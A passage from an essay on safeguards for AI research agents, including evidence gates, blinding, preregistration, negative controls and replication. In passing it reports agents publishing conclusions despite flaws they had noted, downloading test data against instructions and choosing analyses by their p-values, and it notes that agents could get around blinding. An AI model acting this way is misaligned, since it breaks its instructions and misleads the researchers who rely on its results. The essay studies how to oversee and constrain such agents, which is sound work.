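An audit comes after the research, and someone has to act on it. A gate is stricter because the harness blocks the agent from continuing until a coded condition is met. Gates address a failure that AutoResearchEval documented, in which agents wrote down a critical flaw and published the conclusion anyway.

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a harness that checks for a logged run and its output files. If the experiment finished but the agent failed to log it properly, the agent usually gets one or two more attempts to supply the evidence. This limit keeps the agent from retrying until something passes. But the agent is allowed to recreate the run's identifier and log files again, so it writes part of the evidence the harness uses to check its work. A record is more trustworthy if the harness writes it while the program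 runs and the agent can't edit it.

Before the agent writes a paper, SAGE, the system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, gives it a list of the values it may report. Afterwards, a program compares every number in the paper's tables with the measured values and blanks out any that doesn't match within 1 percent.

Such a tolerance gets weaker as a project grows, unless the check also ties each number to its own experiment. Suppose a project has recorded 200 error rates, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 5 and 50 percent. Each one covers about 0.87 percent of that scale, so the chance that an invented number matches at least one of them is roughly

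1 − (1 − 0.0087)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83

SAGE also has a procedure for failed experiments. The model proposes three to five explanations and cites evidence for each. A separate critic scores them, and a fixed rule determines the repair. If another judge is confident that the run produced valid data, the system can't reject the hypothesis just because the effect was small or negative. This keeps negative results that a search for good scores would tend to discard.

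With this procedure, SAGE obtained real measurements on 11 of 12 topics, while the same harness with ordinary reflection obtained them on 5. Two of the simpler version's failures came from a technical fault unrelated to the method, and without those topics the counts are 9 of 10 and 5 of 10. On the one topic where SAGE failed, it wrote no paper, while the simpler version wrote one with unsupported claims. Considering several explanations seems to have helped. Papers from the full system scored between 5 and 8 out of 10, and those written when it could propose only one explanation scored between 3 and 7. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, and a language model gave the scores.

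The gate itself caused some errors. In one paper, it blanked a standard deviation of 0.0002 in the table because it could not verify the number, but left the same number in the text. In another, a bug made the gate misread commas and blank 24 correct values, turning 13,365,000 into "13,---,000". The faulty check in the AI CUDA Engineer instead let false results through.

### Counting the tests an agent left out

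Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, describe a gate that also covers how the agent selected its results. Before the agent can start writing, the harness checks several conditions in code, including these:

1. At least one run succeeded and produced a value for the main measure.
2. Every reported number appears in the text that the programs printed.
3. The program loaded the dataset from disk.
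4. If the agent reports two or more p-values, it has corrected them for every test it ran, including those it dropped.
5. The headline result comes from an analysis that the data supported.

The fourth condition uses information that a reader of the paper doesn't have. Suppose an agent runs 20 tests, reports four of them, and has a p-value of 0.01 for the best one. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for multiple tests, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The result looks significant if only the four reported tests are counted, because the threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, but counting all 20 lowers the threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the result is not significant. A reader can't tell which threshold applies without a log of every test.

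The second condition is the plain search from the mirroring example, which can pass a real number attached to the wrong claim. To catch such errors, OmniScientist uses a later check that matches each claim to a recorded analysis.

Another rule lets OmniScientist's harness send the agent back for a new idea, up to twice, when an experiment finds no effect. This could encourage false positives, much as rerunning an experiment until it looks significant does. With three ideas that have no real effect, the chance of at least one false success rises from 5 to about 14 percent, unless the correction for multiple tests also counts the abandoned ideas. Still, some of OmniScientist's papers report that the data refuted a hypothesis. SAGE instead protects valid negative results, which discourages false positives.

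Li and colleagues ran the system on 36 public datasets, and with Claude Sonnet 5 it produced a paper for each. They don't report how many false claims appeared with and without the gate, so the runs don't show how many errors it prevented. They state that the checks "mathematically guarantee" that every claim can be traced to evidence, but their own scores give reason for doubt. Two language models rated factual accuracy by whether the headline numbers could be traced to the recorded results. Papers by Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 7.7 out of 10, while those by Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model subject to the same checks, averaged 4.8. One of Claude's papers, on condensed matter, scored 1. Such low scores mean that either untraceable numbers got past the gate or the judges were unreliable.

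### When the number is real and the claim is wrong

A gate can confirm that a program produced a number, but not that the experiment measured the right thing. In OmniScientist's study of earthquake recordings, for example, the agent noticed that one recording labelled as background noise looked like an earthquake. It wrote a detector and found sudden bursts of coordinated shaking in 163 of 750 recordings labelled as noise (21.7 percent). The number came from real code and real data, and it held up when the agent varied the detector's settings.

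But a caption in the paper describes 21.7 percent of the noise labels as "real events". The detector measured bursts of shaking, which a passing lorry can also cause. The share ranged from 0 to 65 percent across networks of recording stations, so local conditions or equipment may explain some of the bursts. Comparing the times of the bursts with recordings from nearby stations would help show whether they were real events, but the gate did not require this.

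A paper can also describe its method wrongly even when every number is right. One of SAGE's papers named Friedman-1 as its dataset, but the program had used data on California house prices. A paper by the second version of the AI Scientist reported using two standard particle physics simulators, but its code had generated its own labels and fitted a simple formula to them. A harness could catch some of these errors by comparing the datasets and software named in the paper with those the program loaded. SAGE's developers consider the wider problem of verifying a paper's description of its method unsolved.

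Code can also test parts of an experiment's design. In the mirroring study, a harness could reject any comparison in which one classifier trained for more steps than the other. That rule would catch the unfair comparison every time, but someone would have to think of it first. It would also reject valid experiments in a study of training time.

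## Which of science's safeguards against self-deception work for agents?

A coded rule catches only the errors its author foresaw. Scientists can't foresee all their own errors either, so they have developed procedures that also guard against unforeseen ones. Feynman (1974) explained why scientists need these procedures in *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at Caltech. The physicist Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil fall, but his value was slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later physicists reached the right value only gradually, with each new result a little higher than the last.

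According to Feynman, physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, and those who got a number close to his didn't look so hard. This is the same one-sided scrutiny that disappointing runs get, except that the physicists favoured the accepted value. Suppose the accepted value is 100, the true value is 108, and selective checking leaves each team's result halfway between the truth and the last published figure. Successive teams would publish 104, 106, 107 and 107.5, all below the true value, even if every mistake they corrected was real.

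Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, looked for this pattern in 83 measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They used chi-squared, which adds up the squared distances between the measurements and a reference value, in units of the stated uncertainty. If the reference is right, the sum should be about 1 per measurement. It was 1.6 when they compared each result with the average accepted at the time and 3.0 with the modern value, so the results were closer to what physicists expected at the time than to the modern value. Klein and Roodman call this evidence circumstantial because they chose the four quantities themselves and because a flaw shared by several experiments would produce the same result.

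### Hiding the answer

Blind analysis hides the result until the analyst has made every choice that could change it. Frank Dunnington, who published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1932, asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Without knowing the true angle, Dunnington could not work out his result, so he could not steer it towards a value he liked.

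Modern experiments do this in software. The KTeV collaboration, which studied the decay of particles called kaons, had its program display

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where the program picked the sign and the constant C at random and kept both secret. The physicists could see that a correction had changed the answer, but not whether it had brought the answer closer to earlier results.

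Very small choices can add up to a discovery. In an example from Klein and Roodman, physicists start with 2,500 background events and apply ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90 percent. If they tune the rules while watching the result, and each rule keeps 1 percent more events than it should, the false signal is

(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1

standard deviations above the background.

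Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding needs two parties, a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who works without it. An agent's harness could serve as the data manager, since it already controls what the model sees. In the mirroring experiment, the harness could train both classifiers and show the agent their error rates, labeled A and B at random. The agent would decide which runs to exclude and finish its analysis before learning which classifier had the mirrored pictures.

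Hiding the labels would be safer here than adding a secret constant to the error rate, because the constant could turn the suspicious 0.9 percent into an ordinary 7.4 percent. The agent would then lose its only clue that test pictures had leaked into the training set.

This scheme is a proposal without test results, but two earlier findings suggest that hiding information can help. Zhang and Li's agents followed reversed evidence far more often when codes replaced the gene names. Luo and colleagues found that research systems often chose experiments by their test scores when those scores were visible.

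Agents also make blinding harder. An agent with command-line access might open the label file. It might also infer the labels from the running time, because the mirrored training set is twice as large. DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data against its instructions, so the labels have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. If the dataset is public, the model may have learned the published answer in training, which no harness can hide.

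Perfect blinding would not reveal that one classifier had trained for twice as long as another. Klein and Roodman stress that blinding removes only the experimenter's influence on the result, not faults in the instrument or the approach. Hiding too much can also make researchers miss a discovery. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was searching for a rare decay and spent his time reducing background noise, because an earlier experiment had suggested that the decay was at least a hundred times rarer than it was. The signal had been visible in his data from the first day. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want other sciences to adopt blind analysis, say that researchers should test how well it works rather than assume that it does.

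### Fixing the plan first

Researchers who preregister a study file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see any data. This makes it harder to invent a hypothesis to fit the result, or to try several analyses and report the best one. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the outcome. Feynman had asked scientists to make the same commitment.

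Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. The data supported it in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

Selection may explain part of the gap. Researchers might choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as old findings they want to recheck, and those ideas would fail more often in any format. But selection of this kind can't easily explain the 96 percent. If researchers report every test honestly, the share of positive results is

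(share of true hypotheses × power) + (share of false hypotheses × false positive rate)

where power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, tests with 90 percent power would support only 90 percent of them. Some negative results were probably never published, or turned positive during the analysis. Ordinary preregistration, where no journal commits itself in advance, has a more mixed record.

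Agents don't always share human scientists' preference for positive results. In the society of 936 agents, most studies reported no support for their main hypothesis. But an agent trying to get a high score can run many analyses in an afternoon, which is what preregistration is meant to prevent.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system that works somewhat like preregistration. They named it POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. It works in rounds:

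1. A design agent receives the hypothesis, the names of the available tables and columns, and the p-values of earlier tests, but never the data. It proposes a test that should find nothing if the hypothesis is false.
2. Another call to the model judges whether the test really bears on the hypothesis, and discards it if not.
3. An execution agent analyses the data and returns a p-value.
4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across tests. POPPER accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10, or gives up after a set number of tests.

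The conversion is e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The numbers in the paper's example fit κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. The hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
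| Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the pathway's? | None, test failed | 0.5 (apparently) | 1.3 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits linked to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

If the hypothesis is false, each e-value averages at most 1, and their product has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 10. This holds however many tests the agent runs and whenever it stops. If an agent instead repeats ordinary tests until one looks significant, its chance of a false positive has no such limit.

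The developers tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, using shuffled data with no real effects. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, POPPER accepted 8 to 10 percent of the hypotheses, about as intended. On the original data, it accepted 58 to 64 percent of the hypotheses that the developers took to be true. Without the relevance check in the second step, false acceptances on the shuffled data rose to between 13 and 34 percent. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reached 23 percent on one set and 78 percent on another. The mathematical guarantee applies only if each test follows from the hypothesis and each p-value is correct, so it depends on the models' judgement.

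POPPER also fixes the question in advance but not the analysis. The execution agent inspects the data before it chooses a statistical test, so it could try several tests and return the smallest p-value. A stricter harness would make the agent submit its analysis code before it sees the data.

A harness can easily lock and date a plan, but it is harder to ensure that the agent wrote the plan before it knew the result. A psychologist who needs 200 volunteers can't easily run the study in secret first, but an agent can train a small classifier a dozen times and then write a plan that predicts the result it has already seen. To prevent this, the harness would have to withhold the data or the computing time until it has locked the plan. It would also have to count abandoned plans, as OmniScientist's gate counts dropped tests. A full registered report for agents, in which a reviewer accepts the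 plan and the harness then publishes the result whatever it is, is another proposal without test results.

### Running the analysis on noise

A negative control is a test in which the effect should not appear. If it does, something else must be producing it. Feynman's example was a 1937 experiment in which a man named Young tried to teach rats to enter the third door from wherever he released them. The rats instead kept going to the door where they had last found food. They still recognised it even after Young made the doors look alike, changed the smells and covered the corridor. They failed only when he put the corridor on sand, because they had been recognising the door by the sound of the floor. Feynman complained that later researchers ignored this work and kept running rats in the old way.

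In the mirroring experiment, an agent could randomly shuffle the labels of all the pictures and run its program unchanged. With ten equally common kinds of picture, the error rate should be about 90 percent. If copies of test pictures have leaked into the training set, the error rate will be much lower, because the classifier can memorise their random labels. But this control would not reveal the unfair comparison, because neither classifier could learn anything useful from random labels, however long it trained.

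*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) applied negative controls to the agent itself. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, 11 datasets with a yes-or-no question about each. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each real dataset 100 times, along with 100 versions in which every column had been shuffled separately to destroy any relationship between columns.

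In both groups, the researchers made changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with codes, swapped the names around, or told the agent to expect a yes or a no. They then applied two tests:

- The Yes check asks whether the average score on the real data is significantly above 50.
- The Overlap check compares the spread of scores on real and shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of scores are completely separate, and 1 means that they are identical. The agent passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

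Five datasets passed both tests and six failed at least one. The table shows five of the 11.

| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better student ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
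| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

The six failures are less serious than they sound, because in five of them the agent's average answer was already no, so the tests did not overturn a positive conclusion. In the sixth, the school question, the average answer was yes but there was too much overlap. The two averages are still far apart. The overlap comes from the wide spread of answers on the real data, and the question would have passed with a cut-off of 0.3.

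Relying on a single run is riskier, because the agent answered yes in at least one run on every dataset. It also sometimes reported effects in pure noise. With shuffled data on whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, it calculated p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which show no sign of an effect, and still gave a score of 80. In other runs, it tried several models and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

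The model couldn't estimate the stability of its conclusions well enough to replace the repeated runs. A second instance of the model read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reasonable reanalyses would give a higher score. On real data, its estimates correlated at 0.34 with the share of other runs that scored higher. On shuffled data, where a warning would be most useful, the correlation was 0.18. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis.

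Agents make this safeguard much more practical. A human analyst who has seen the real data can't forget it, but each new session of an agent starts without that knowledge. For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs were enough to settle the verdict. With fewer than about 50 runs, however, the school question got the same verdict as in the full set less than half the time, and the mortgage verdict didn't become stable until about 100 runs.

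But shuffling removes misleading patterns along with real ones. If richer schools have both smaller classes and better results, an agent that mistakes the effect of wealth for that of class size could pass both tests every time. The mortgage question no longer passed when Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the pure noise with data in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1 percent of the variation, because the agent tended to say yes to this tiny effect as well. The tests covered only one main agent and used published datasets that the model may have seen in training.

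### Planting a false signal

Researchers can use a negative control to check whether an agent finds something that isn't there. They can also plant a signal and check whether the agent notices it. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, secretly planted a signal in their detectors. Their colleagues knew that such a test might come, but not when. They found the signal, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before the organisers revealed in March 2011 that it was fake.

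Klein and Roodman describe how false signals can also be used for blinding. Physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory wanted to count solar neutrinos without knowing the running total, so they added an unknown number of false events to the data. The false events have to resemble real ones closely, or analysts will recognise them.

A research agent's harness could plant errors, such as leaked test images or a swapped label, instead of signals. Cui's InquiTree benchmark fed agents false results in this way. A laboratory could do the same during real projects to measure how often its own agents notice. If they caught 6 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate would be 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 to 54 percent.

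Using the method on agents avoids its main drawback, which is that people may spend months on a fake result. A harness can copy a project in the middle of a run, plant the error in the copy and delete the copy afterwards, so that the false result never reaches the real project's notes. The hard part is choosing the errors, because someone has to invent them. Agents may also do well on planted errors yet miss the ones they make themselves, just as the models in Khullar's study judged other models' patches more accurately than their own. Using agents' past mistakes as the planted errors might help. Running such tests during real projects is also an untested proposal.

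### Repeating the work independently

Replication can expose an error specific to one team or instrument. In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The physicists had done the analysis blind, and they got nearly the same result when they repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable in the timing system. In 2012, other detectors at the same laboratory found no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light.

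The repeat with shorter pulses could rule out some explanations, but not the cable, because both measurements relied on it. An agent that reruns its program with new seeds has the same problem. In the traffic sign experiment, for example, every run used the same wrong labels. For a more independent replication, a second agent would need to write its own code from the description, without seeing the first agent's program or result. Two groups of people can similarly use KTeV's method of hiding answers to analyse the same data with different secret constants, so that neither can adjust its answer to match the other's.

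Independent analysts often disagree even when they share the data. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015), in *Many hands make tight work*, asked 29 research teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link. In the median estimate, dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to receive a red card, but estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong effect. A reader who saw only one of the 29 analyses could not tell how much the answer depended on the analyst's choices.

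Rewolinski and colleagues used the same football data as one of their 11 datasets, so they could compare agents with people. Three data scientists scored the human teams' reports on the same scale as the agent's. About 76 percent of the human analyses and 86 percent of the agent's came out as a yes. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's formed two tight clusters, around 70 and 40. An agent can produce a hundred analyses with far less effort than 29 teams need, but those analyses seem to reflect fewer different opinions. Switching to another base model only partly helps, because models tend to share errors.

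Feynman recommended a simpler kind of replication. When a psychology student told him she wanted to repeat a known rat experiment under new conditions, he advised her to reproduce the original result in her own laboratory first, so that she would know any difference came from the new conditions. Her professor would not let her, because someone had already done that experiment. The AI Scientist made the same mistake in the cross-validation study by not rerunning the ordinary method for comparison. For an agent, rerunning the baseline often means submitting one more job, and a harness could reject any comparison without a rerun baseline.
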